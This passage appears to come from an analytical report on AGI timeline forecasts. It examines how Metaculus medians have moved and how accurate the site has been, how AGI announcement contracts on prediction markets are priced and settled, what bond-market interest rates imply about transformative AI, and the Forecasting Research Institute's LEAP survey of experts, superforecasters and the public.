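
These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on the stronger question, a forecast loses half its weight once about 60 newer ones have come in. The latest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight, and the latest 300 carry about 97%. The headline "1,900 forecasters" is misleading because a few hundred people who have forecast or updated recently almost entirely determine the median. Their views are also not fully independent, because they can see the community forecast and copy it. Metaculus hides it only when a question first opens, so that the first few answers don't sway everyone else.

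Metaculus will score forecasters on each AGI question only when it resolves. The score will be an average over time, so if a forecaster said 2062 in 2020 and switched to 2030 in 2024, each forecast will count in proportion to how long it stood. Metaculus uses this method to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date.

That incentive is weak for an event that may be decades away. The weaker question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If it closes early because an AI has passed the tests, forecasters keep only the points they have accumulated by then, which may be fewer than they expected. Metaculus's yearly leaderboards and tournament prizes reward accuracy on questions that have resolved, so someone who wants to win one would do better to forecast something that resolves soon, such as an upcoming election. People who update their AGI forecasts presumably do it mostly because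 the subject interests them.

### How the dates have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the weaker question's median had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives 2062 as the stronger question's median in 2020. The table adds readings from Metaculus' pages and, for February and March 2026, from two Longterm Wiki copies of the stronger question, *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*. Brackets show quartiles where the pages give them.

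| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | 2062 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025, October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027, April 2043) |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026, April 2038) |
| March 2025 | 2026 (2025, 2029) | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028, June 2045) |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
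| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026, March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029, June 2041) |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026, November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028, October 2036) |

The median forecast on the stronger question shifted about 30 years earlier between 2020 and December 2024, and has since fluctuated between 2030 and 2033.

The weaker question's median moved later for most of the last two years. The median date for weakly general AI was two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. This resembles Platt's law, with a wait of two years instead of thirty. The pattern wasn't perfect, since in March 2025 the median was still in 2026. It broke in July 2026, when the wait fell to about 13 months.

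In the five weeks to the July reading, the weaker question's median moved nearly ten months earlier and the stronger question's moved 27 months earlier. Forecasters added 65 comments to the weaker question after the June reading, more than in the previous eight months. Metaculus pages stored in July and October show identical figures, so the October copy probably repeats July's, and the current medians may differ.

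### Why a median can move later while AI improves

The simplest reason is that time passes. Suppose a share *p* of a forecast's probability was on dates that have now gone by without the event. If the forecaster learns nothing else, they must scale the remaining probability up to 100%, and the new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability reached (1 + *p*)/2.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a 25% chance in December 2024 that weakly general AI would arrive by September 2025. It didn't, so if nothing else had changed, the new median should have been the date at which the old cumulative probability curve reached 62.5%. A straight line between the old median and upper quartile puts that at about May 2028, which is probably a little late because such curves flatten out. The actual median in October 2025 was October 2027. The passing of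 time without such a system is therefore enough to explain the median's whole delay, and forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic.

About 42% of the probability in the December 2024 forecast fell before July 2026. Excluding that share, the same calculation gives a median in spring 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was September 2027, more than a year earlier. Forecasters had clearly responded to progress in AI, even though the median shown on Metaculus was nine months later than in December 2024. Passing time has continued to push the median later since July. The lower quartile of the July forecast was 23 September 2026, so if nothing else had changed, the median would now be between September 2027 and November 2029.

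On the stronger question, the median forecast moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, even though AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. The passage of time without such a system arriving can explain only part of that shift. At most about a tenth of the probability in the February forecast fell on dates that had passed by October, and ruling out those dates would have moved the median later by about a year and a half.

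Robotics probably accounts for some of the rest, because progress in mathematics and coding doesn't help a robot to assemble a model car. A third Metaculus question, on how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, supports this. In July 2026 the median of 357 forecasters was 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Adding medians is a rough method, and the groups of forecasters differ. Still, it would be strange to expect superintelligence before general AI unless something other than intelligence, such as the robot task or the old benchmarks, was delaying the forecast date for general AI.

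Old benchmarks can lead forecasters to predict a later date even if they think AI could already pass them. Labs have little reason to run a 2021 coding benchmark or let their best model play an Atari game for 100 hours, so a forecaster may add a year or two to allow time for someone to run the tests.

The median can also move because different people are answering. Roughly 300 people joined the stronger question between February and October 2025, bringing it from 1,499 forecasters to about 1,800. Under the weighting formula, the latest 300 forecasts would carry about 98% of the weight. Some of those were updates from existing forecasters, so the newcomers had only part of that weight. The published figures don't show how much of the median's movement came from people changing their minds and how much from more cautious people joining, so small movements in either direction are best ignored.

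### How accurate Metaculus has been

Metaculus has a good record on yes-or-no questions in general. Its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, whereas always answering 50% would score 0.25. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* found a score of 0.127 across all questions, about half the 0.247 a forecaster would have scored using only how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved "yes".

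The record on AI is worse. The same comparison gave scores of 0.210 for Metaculus and 0.248 for the simple method. In an analysis for Metaculus, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred scored 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and got 0.207. They were responding to a claim that the platform did little better than chance on AI, based on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions.

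A score of 0.207 could mean that the forecasters were poor or that the questions were hard. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than that on average when the chance of the event is between about 30% and 70%. When Mühlbacher and colleagues simulated the outcomes of the 64 questions, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. An earlier check, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found a score of 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 that perfect calibration would have produced. The forecasters seem to have known how uncertain they were, which is useful, but their forecasts did not reduce the uncertainty by much.

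For questions about numbers and dates, Mühlbacher and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With the range of possible answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − *o*(*x*))² d*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the forecast chance that the answer is *x* or less, and *o*(*x*) is 1 if it turned out to be and 0 otherwise. This amounts to averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. On 88 questions about AI, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people, the community scored 0.096. A flat forecast that treated every answer in the range as equally likely scored 0.172.

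A flat forecast is easy to beat when the range is wide, so that result may look better than it is. In early 2025 the stronger AGI question accepted dates up to 2199, so a flat forecast from 2020 would have had a median of about 2110. The AI questions also covered subjects such as funding, legislation and the popularity of research fields, and Mühlbacher and colleagues warn that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

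*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also found that Metaculus was less accurate on questions where the community's view had changed a lot during the second half of the question's lifetime, though those questions may have been harder. The community's view on both AGI questions has changed by decades. In 2023, the median forecast for the weaker question was January 2026, which passed without the question resolving. This is only mild evidence against the forecasters, who had given even odds that the question would still be unresolved by then.

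### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus' professional forecasters were still ahead of its bots in May 2026, and a straight-line extrapolation suggested that the bots would overtake them around June 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional short-range questions. Most of the leading systems came from forecasting start-ups, and general-purpose chatbots were about six months behind. Metaculus leaves bots out of the community forecast by default, so their success has not directly changed the AGI medians.

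It also gives little information about when AGI will arrive. Alexander finds that the usual methods fail only for AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters underestimate every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one. A single 5% event is weak evidence against a forecaster, but Todd found that superforecasters also underestimated AI progress over an 18-month period.

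The date of AGI also depends on things like regulation and investment, so forecasting it well means working out what would happen if each changed. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and would not guess how it compared with the average smart person.

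## Markets that trade on AGI

In June 2026, traders on the exchange Kalshi put the chance that a company would announce AGI before 2029 at 64%. Metaculus forecasters that month did not expect the first general AI system until 2033. Both forecasts could be right, because a company can announce AGI whenever it likes, but the system in the Metaculus question has to pass four tests. The main real-money contracts on AGI, on Kalshi and Polymarket, are about announcements.

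### The contracts and their prices

Kalshi's broadest contract pays a dollar if any company announces by a deadline that it has achieved AGI. Solflare, a crypto wallet that also offers the contract, gives the rules in its listing *When will any company achieve AGI?* The company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, so claiming to have a "near-AGI" system does not count. A private company qualifies if at least two news outlets on a set list have covered its finances or corporate profile.

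A narrower Kalshi contract depends on OpenAI alone and, according to Solflare, uses OpenAI as the source to settle it. Polymarket has a similar contract, but few people trade it. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the total traded at $78,000 in June 2026. By comparison, The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

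Manifold uses play money, and its users write their own questions. Some of these questions are about whether AGI exists, even if no one has announced it.

| What has to happen | Exchange | Date of price | Chance by each deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | Early 2025 | End of 2025: 24% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | Early 2025 | End of 2025: 27% |
| AGI exists | Manifold | Early 2025 | End of 2025: 14%; 2027: 47%; 2028: 57% |
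| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | April 2026 | End of 2026: 15%; 2027: 26%; 2029: 44% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | June 2026 | End of 2026: 12% |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | June 2026 | End of 2028: 64%; 2029: 71%; 2030: 73% |

The deadline at the end of 2025 passed without an announcement from OpenAI. The contracts for 2026 have less than four weeks left.

The exchanges also differ in who decides whether a contract pays. On Kalshi a member of staff does, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes by vote. They stake their UMA to vote and forfeit some of it if they are on the losing side, which gives them a reason to vote the way they expect others to. An executive's remark in an interview would be more likely to cause a dispute than an official statement from OpenAI.

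The outcome of a prediction market can depend on who decides how it resolves. On Manifold, a user called RemNi created a series of markets, one for each year, on whether AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and later deleted the account. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator collected notes from the comments and from other moderators on how to settle the whole series. Since November 2025 the markets have followed another Manifold question, on the specific year in which AGI arrives. If that question resolves "no" for a given year and all earlier ones, so does RemNi's market for that year. If it resolves "yes", the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", according to Manifold. People who bought shares in 2024 therefore now depend on the moderators' judgment, which they had no reason to consider when they bought.

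### What an announcement contract measures

By mid-2026, traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. Two months earlier, they had given OpenAI a 44% chance. If opinion hadn't shifted much in between, they saw at least a 27% chance that another company would announce AGI and OpenAI wouldn't. The rules of the market covering any company don't require the company to be a leading lab or its claim to be true, so a start-up seeking publicity could settle the contract. The price therefore partly reflects companies' incentive to claim AGI, whether or not they have built it.

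The error can also go the other way, because a company might have human-level AI but avoid the term, for instance because it would attract regulators. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading the any-company contract, so the people who know most about a company's plans can't legally correct the price.

Under a former term of their agreement, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the companies reportedly defined as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. One commenter on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* thought this made a claim unlikely for years. Another replied that a statement by a top executive such as Sam Altman would count for the market, whatever the contract said.

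Value The Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* reported in April 2026 that the agreement on AGI had ended. If so, OpenAI no longer has a reason to hurry an announcement to free itself from Microsoft, or to delay one to avoid a dispute over the profit test. This would make the contract an even weaker guide to human-level AI, because OpenAI, much like any other company, could now claim AGI without meeting an outside standard.

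### How a wrong price can last for years

Even if traders all agree on the chance of an announcement, a contract's price can differ from it, because buyers give up the interest their money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose traders put the chance at 40%, the contract settles in four years, and a safe investment pays 4% a year. A dollar received in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about 85.5 cents, today. A YES contract is then worth 40% of that, about 34 cents, and a NO contract 60%, about 51 cents.

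YES and NO together cost a dollar, so NO costs less than 51 cents only when YES costs more than 49. At any YES price between 34 and 49 cents, nobody gains by buying either side, and the price can stay where it is. In general, if traders believe the chance is *q*, the interest rate is *r* and the contract settles in *T* years, the YES price can be anywhere in the range

*q* / (1 + *r*)^*T* ≤ YES price ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

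The width of the range is 1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*, whatever the traders believe. It is 14.5 cents for four years and about four cents for one year.

Exchanges can narrow the range by paying interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, valuing each position at its last traded price. Only US users with an average balance of at least $250 qualify, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time. Polymarket pays a 4% reward on some contracts "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but in March 2026 the eligible contracts covered elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, not AGI.

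Fees widen the range further. In a filing with its regulator, Kalshi gave its trading fee as 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), rounded up to the next cent, where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. For 100 contracts at 40 cents, the fee is $1.68. Allium's *Kalshi Fees* gives the same formula but notes that some products have their own fees. On technology contracts, Polymarket charges only the "taker", the trader who accepts an existing offer. Its fee is 0.05 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*), or $1.20 for the same trade.

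For traders who believe the chance is 40%, these terms give the following ranges:

| Terms | Most they would pay for YES | Most they would pay for NO | YES prices that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fees or interest | 34 cents | 51 cents | 34 to 49 cents |
| Polymarket's fee, no interest | 33 cents | 50 cents | 33 to 50 cents |
| Kalshi's interest, no fee | 39 cents | 59 cents | 39 to 41 cents |
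| Kalshi's interest and fee | 38 cents | 57 cents | 38 to 43 cents |

The same calculation can convert a price into a range of probability estimates. In April, traders paid 44 cents for a Kalshi contract that requires OpenAI to announce AGI by the end of 2029. If Kalshi paid no interest and charged no fees, that price would be consistent with any estimate from 35% to 51%. With Kalshi's actual interest and fee, the range is about 41% to 47%. For Americans on Kalshi, discounting is therefore a smaller problem than the wording of the contract. It matters much more for long contracts on Polymarket and for Kalshi users who earn no interest.

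These ranges assume that traders hold their contracts until settlement. A trader who expects the price to jump next month can buy now and sell then, so a price inside the range may still change in response to news.

The any-company contract may show the effect of discounting. Its prices imply a 7% chance that the first announcement will come in 2029 and only a 2% chance for 2030. It's hard to see why the chance would fall so steeply. A trader who thought 2030 more likely than that could buy YES for the end of 2030 at 73 cents and NO for the end of 2029 at 29 cents. One of the two always pays a dollar, and both pay if the first announcement comes in 2030. The pair costs about $1.05 with fees, so the trader is in effect paying five cents for a chance at a second dollar. But the trade could tie up the money for four and a half years, and a trader who gets no interest from Kalshi could lose up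 to 20 cents in interest. Few people would make the trade for that reason, so the odd price can persist.

When few people trade, one person can also move the price a lot. On the Manifold market about OpenAI in 2025, the commenter who said that OpenAI only had to make the claim bet 500 units of play money against it, which lowered the market's estimate from 23% to 15%.

### The same question on Manifold and Metaculus

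Differences in wording make it hard to compare a market with a forecasting platform, but Manifold runs a copy of the stronger Metaculus question with identical criteria. In April 2026 its date was May 2036, apparently from 23 traders. The Metaculus median, from about 1,900 forecasters, was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June, so the market's date appears to be more than three years later.

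Most of that gap probably comes from the way the two sites summarise opinion, so the 23 traders and the 1,900 forecasters may hardly disagree. Manifold labels its date "expected", which means an average, and very late dates pull an average well past the median that Metaculus shows. If each 25% of the probability in the June Metaculus forecast is spread evenly over its range of dates up to June 2041, the forecast's average matches Manifold's date as long as the dates in the remaining 25% average about 2049. That is quite plausible, since Manifold's scale runs to 2100.

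The Information reported that Manifold traders thought it "a coin flip" whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. If that date came from this market, The Information mistook an average for a median, and the date at which traders saw even odds was probably several years earlier.

The Metaculus median has since moved to April 2030, according to a Metaculus reading that appears to date from November 2026. Manifold's figure dates from April, which is too old for a comparison.

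Manifold users have also bet on whether the Metaculus tests are strict enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator will not consider the system that eventually passes them general enough to be AGI. This is very weak evidence, because only about seven people had traded and the outcome depends on the creator's opinion.

### How accurate the exchanges have been

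Manifold says on its copy of the Metaculus question that it is "very well calibrated", but this claim is about its markets as a whole, most of which have nothing to do with AGI.

The AGI contracts that have expired provide little evidence about calibration. Only one such deadline passes each year, and the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts both depended on the same decision by OpenAI, so they count as a single test. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, Kalshi's 24% for an OpenAI announcement in 2025 gets 0.06 and Polymarket's 27% gets 0.07. Manifold's 14% gets 0.02, though it was for a different event, the existence of AGI. These are good scores, but a forecast of 0% for every AGI contract would have done better.

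Kalshi also offers contracts on the price of computing power, which provide a little more evidence. Fortune (2026) cites a July report by the research firm Allium, which found that two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final figure. Allium concluded that the contracts weren't ready for serious use as protection against price changes. The contracts are new and the price of computing fluctuates, so large errors are less surprising than they would be in an established market. Still, if traders can be off by 10% two days ahead, there is no reason to assume they can accurately predict what AI companies will announce in 2030.

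### What interest rates imply about AI

AI Impacts points out that prediction markets can't reward a correct forecast if the event prevents the payout. Many people think human-level AI could cause human extinction, which would make a winning contract worthless. Winnings would also matter less if AI made everyone rich. Both possibilities make YES contracts less attractive, but the effect on an announcement contract should be small because the contract could pay out well before either happened.

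The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the same reasoning into a way of forecasting transformative AI from bond markets. By transformative AI they meant AI that would either speed up economic growth enormously or kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarcer, so real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) have to rise.

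In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *σg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1, ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. With ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

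Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong about it. A later version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), added evidence from surveys and inflation-linked bonds that long-term real rates rise when people expect faster growth.

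Low interest rates are stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. Suppose transformative AI would make an extra dollar practically worthless to investors, because they would be either dead or extremely rich. They would then value a bond only for the chance that it matures before AI arrives. If the chance of arrival within *T* years is *p*, the yield on a *T*-year bond rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. A 50% chance within 10 years would add 6.9 percentage points to the 10-year rate, which would be hard to miss. A 50% chance within 30 years would add 2.3 points to the 30-year rate, and a 10% chance only about 0.4. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI within a decade, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out by mid-century.

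The extinction half of the argument doesn't need anyone to borrow recklessly, since interest rates would also rise if people merely put less into their pensions. This answers the objection that people who fear the end of the world may not run up debts, because they would be ruined if it didn't come and it makes sense to plan for the futures in which they survive. Many people do behave this way.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the growth half, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the goods people already have, each extra dollar would matter less as they got richer. But if AI led to a treatment that added fifty healthy years to a person's life, people might save more today so they could buy it, which would push rates down. The objection is serious because the value of *σ* in the formula comes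 from experience with ordinary growth, and nobody knows whether it would hold for goods that don't exist yet.

Investors might also not have thought about AI. The usual reply is that anyone who noticed the mistake could profit by betting on higher interest rates, and that the bet would pay off once other investors agreed, even before AI arrived. But other investors could take many years to agree, and a trader who bets too early can run out of money first.

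A more recent paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), suggests that interest rates should rise further than the original argument implies. In its model, people compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, because the wealthy will control more of the AI systems that replace workers. They accept a lower return on productive capital in exchange for that advantage, so borrowers have to offer enough interest to make lending as attractive. One-year rates in the model reach 10% to 16% long before any breakthrough, compared with about 3% without the competition.

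Judging by the 3.5% interest that Kalshi pays on dollar balances, actual short-term rates are far below that level. If the model is right, most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, or don't expect their wealth to decide who controls it. This is compatible with the 64% chance that Kalshi traders gave to an announcement before 2029, because a company could announce AGI years before the technology changed anyone's income.

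## One question put to experts, superforecasters and the public: the LEAP panel

Traders, Metaculus forecasters and AI researchers have mostly answered different questions about human-level AI, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026, the public expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks seven years later than experts did and nine years later than superforecasters.

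### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. More than half were economists or policy specialists, whereas AI Impacts surveys people who publish technical research on AI.

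The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of unusually accurate forecasters. Most had ranked in the top 2% in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

For the public, the institute invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which had lasted for weeks. Too few Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school replied, so it sought out more of both. About 1,400 people took part, and the institute weighted their answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can't correct for the fact that these people have more practice at forecasting than ordinary poll respondents, and probably more interest in it.

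The groups also differ in pay and time spent. Experts receive about $167 per survey and spend a median of 44 minutes on it. Superforecasters receive $83 and spend 90 minutes, and members of the public receive $8 and spend 29 minutes. The institute offers prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules, and gives everyone the resolution criteria and any relevant past figures.

LEAP is the cleanest available comparison of these groups. The 2018 comparison used mismatched definitions, and Walsh relied on readers of a single article. In LEAP, neither the wording nor the timing can explain a gap between the groups, although differences in who joined and how hard they thought still could. To check the effect of effort, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither set consistently expected more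 progress, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the public's forecasts.

The expert sample has its own weakness, a low response rate. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's full lists, 280, or 7%, took part (the rest of the 339 presumably joined on a colleague's recommendation). Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Weighting brought both shares close to their targets and hardly changed the results, so these two imbalances probably matter little. But respondents may also have differed from invitees in ways the institute didn't measure.

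LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, which Sarma and colleagues think may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But some panelists drop out. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

### What the first three waves found

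The first three waves contained 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress in AI. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. For 2030, the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of US work hours and driverless cars to provide 12% of ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected 18% and 20%.

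The two groups' forecasts still overlap a great deal. In a random pairing of an expert with a member of the public, the expert would expect faster progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

In at least one case, the public gave a higher near-term forecast than experts. The public expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, while experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public expected 15% and experts expected 25%.

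Superforecasters were closer to the experts. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases and lower in 26%. One large difference was over driverless cars, which the median superforecaster expected to provide only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030.

### When AGI will exist

The AGI question in wave 8 was about a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, measured by their 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job. The system could cost no more than five times as much as the professionals.

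A footnote in the institute's announcement defines the system differently, as one that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a harder standard, since the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile. Panelists probably saw the more detailed version.

Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065). The institute's summary of the wave includes no AGI forecast from the public, so any comparison with the public has to use other questions.

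Multiplying by the 80% chance that a majority agrees at all gives the experts' overall chances:

| Year | Chance by then, if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between the published dates for those two chances, 2050 and 2065, gives about 2057. The superforecasters' date would be about 2054 if their forecasts had the same spread, but the institute gives no quartiles for them.

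These dates are approximate because the two medians can't strictly be multiplied. The straight line probably also makes the date slightly too late, because the chance of arrival is likely to rise faster just after 2050 than just before 2065.

Even so, 2057 is surprisingly late compared with the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. LEAP's version of AGI should be easier to build, since it requires no physical work, and the experts had seen two and a half more years of progress. The panel's mix of professions might explain some of the difference. Some might also arise because LEAP requires a product on sale and a majority who accept that it qualifies, and both could come years after the technology first works.

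### Eight-hour software tasks

In the same wave, all three groups forecast when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success and how long the record time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20.

Together the two answers show how fast each group expected AI to improve. Going from *h* hours to eight takes log₂(8/*h*) doublings, and dividing the expected wait by that number gives the time per doubling. In the table, the wait runs from the end of 2026 to the middle of the forecast year.

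| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Eight hours reached | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied time per doubling after 2026 | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years |

The three groups gave similar forecasts for 2026, all expecting the record to at least double in the eight months from April to December. They disagreed more about later years, though every group expected a sharp slowdown. Even the superforecasters, who were the most optimistic, expected progress after 2026 to be about half as fast as in those eight months.

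Some panelists may really have expected AI progress to slow down, for example because longer tasks are harder to train on. But medians from separate questions can come from different people, and some respondents may have implied a slowdown without meaning to, by naming a year that sounded reasonable for the eight-hour milestone without checking it against their other answer.

Experts and superforecasters also predicted that AGI would come about twenty years after this milestone. Evidently they didn't think an AI able to do a programmer's full day of work would soon outperform strong professionals in every other desk job.

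### AI's impact by 2040

The institute asked in the first wave how important AI would be by 2040, and repeated the question nine months later in wave 8. Panelists answered using the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

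Each panelist divided 100% among the levels. The table shows the average level each group expected, counting only people who answered both times, so turnover in the panel can't explain the changes.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved furthest and closed about half of their gap with the experts. The public barely moved, so its gap with the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 levels to 0.64. These averages are rough because they treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

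By spring 2026, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in the first wave, though the earlier figure includes experts who didn't answer again. Superforecasters' figures were close to the experts', at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

Three quarters of participants ended within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The most common top choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", though many of those who switched may have needed only a small shift in probability to do so.

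The public was also less optimistic about AI's effects. Only 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But in the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the public also gave a lower chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's median was 35%, against 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. These answers suggest that the public expects AI to do less, whether good or bad.

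### Questions that the panel itself settles

LEAP settles some questions by a later vote of its own panelists, because no official body will certify that AGI exists and forecasters could argue for years about whether a given system qualifies. The vote gives a definite answer, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy.

One such question led to a dispute in November 2025. In the first wave, panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one,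 which leaves about half for the moderate scenario.

Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and so did the press. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds experts gave to the AI companies' timeline. But a share of votes is not a probability. As a commenter on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out, forecasting that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving him a 55% chance of winning.

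The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credited another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with finding the mistake and showed how much it could matter. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress but doesn't entirely trust the panel. This expert thinks that 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if progress isn't. The average vote share to expect is then

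0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 35%. Reading that answer as a probability would overstate the expert's belief in rapid progress by half.

We can't work out how likely the experts thought rapid progress was from the published 23% without knowing how they expected the panel to vote. If they expected the vote shares in the example, their probability of rapid progress would be only 5%. If they expected a unanimous and correct panel, it would be 23%. If they expected 60% of panelists to recognise rapid progress when it happened and 10% to report it when it hadn't, it would be 26%.

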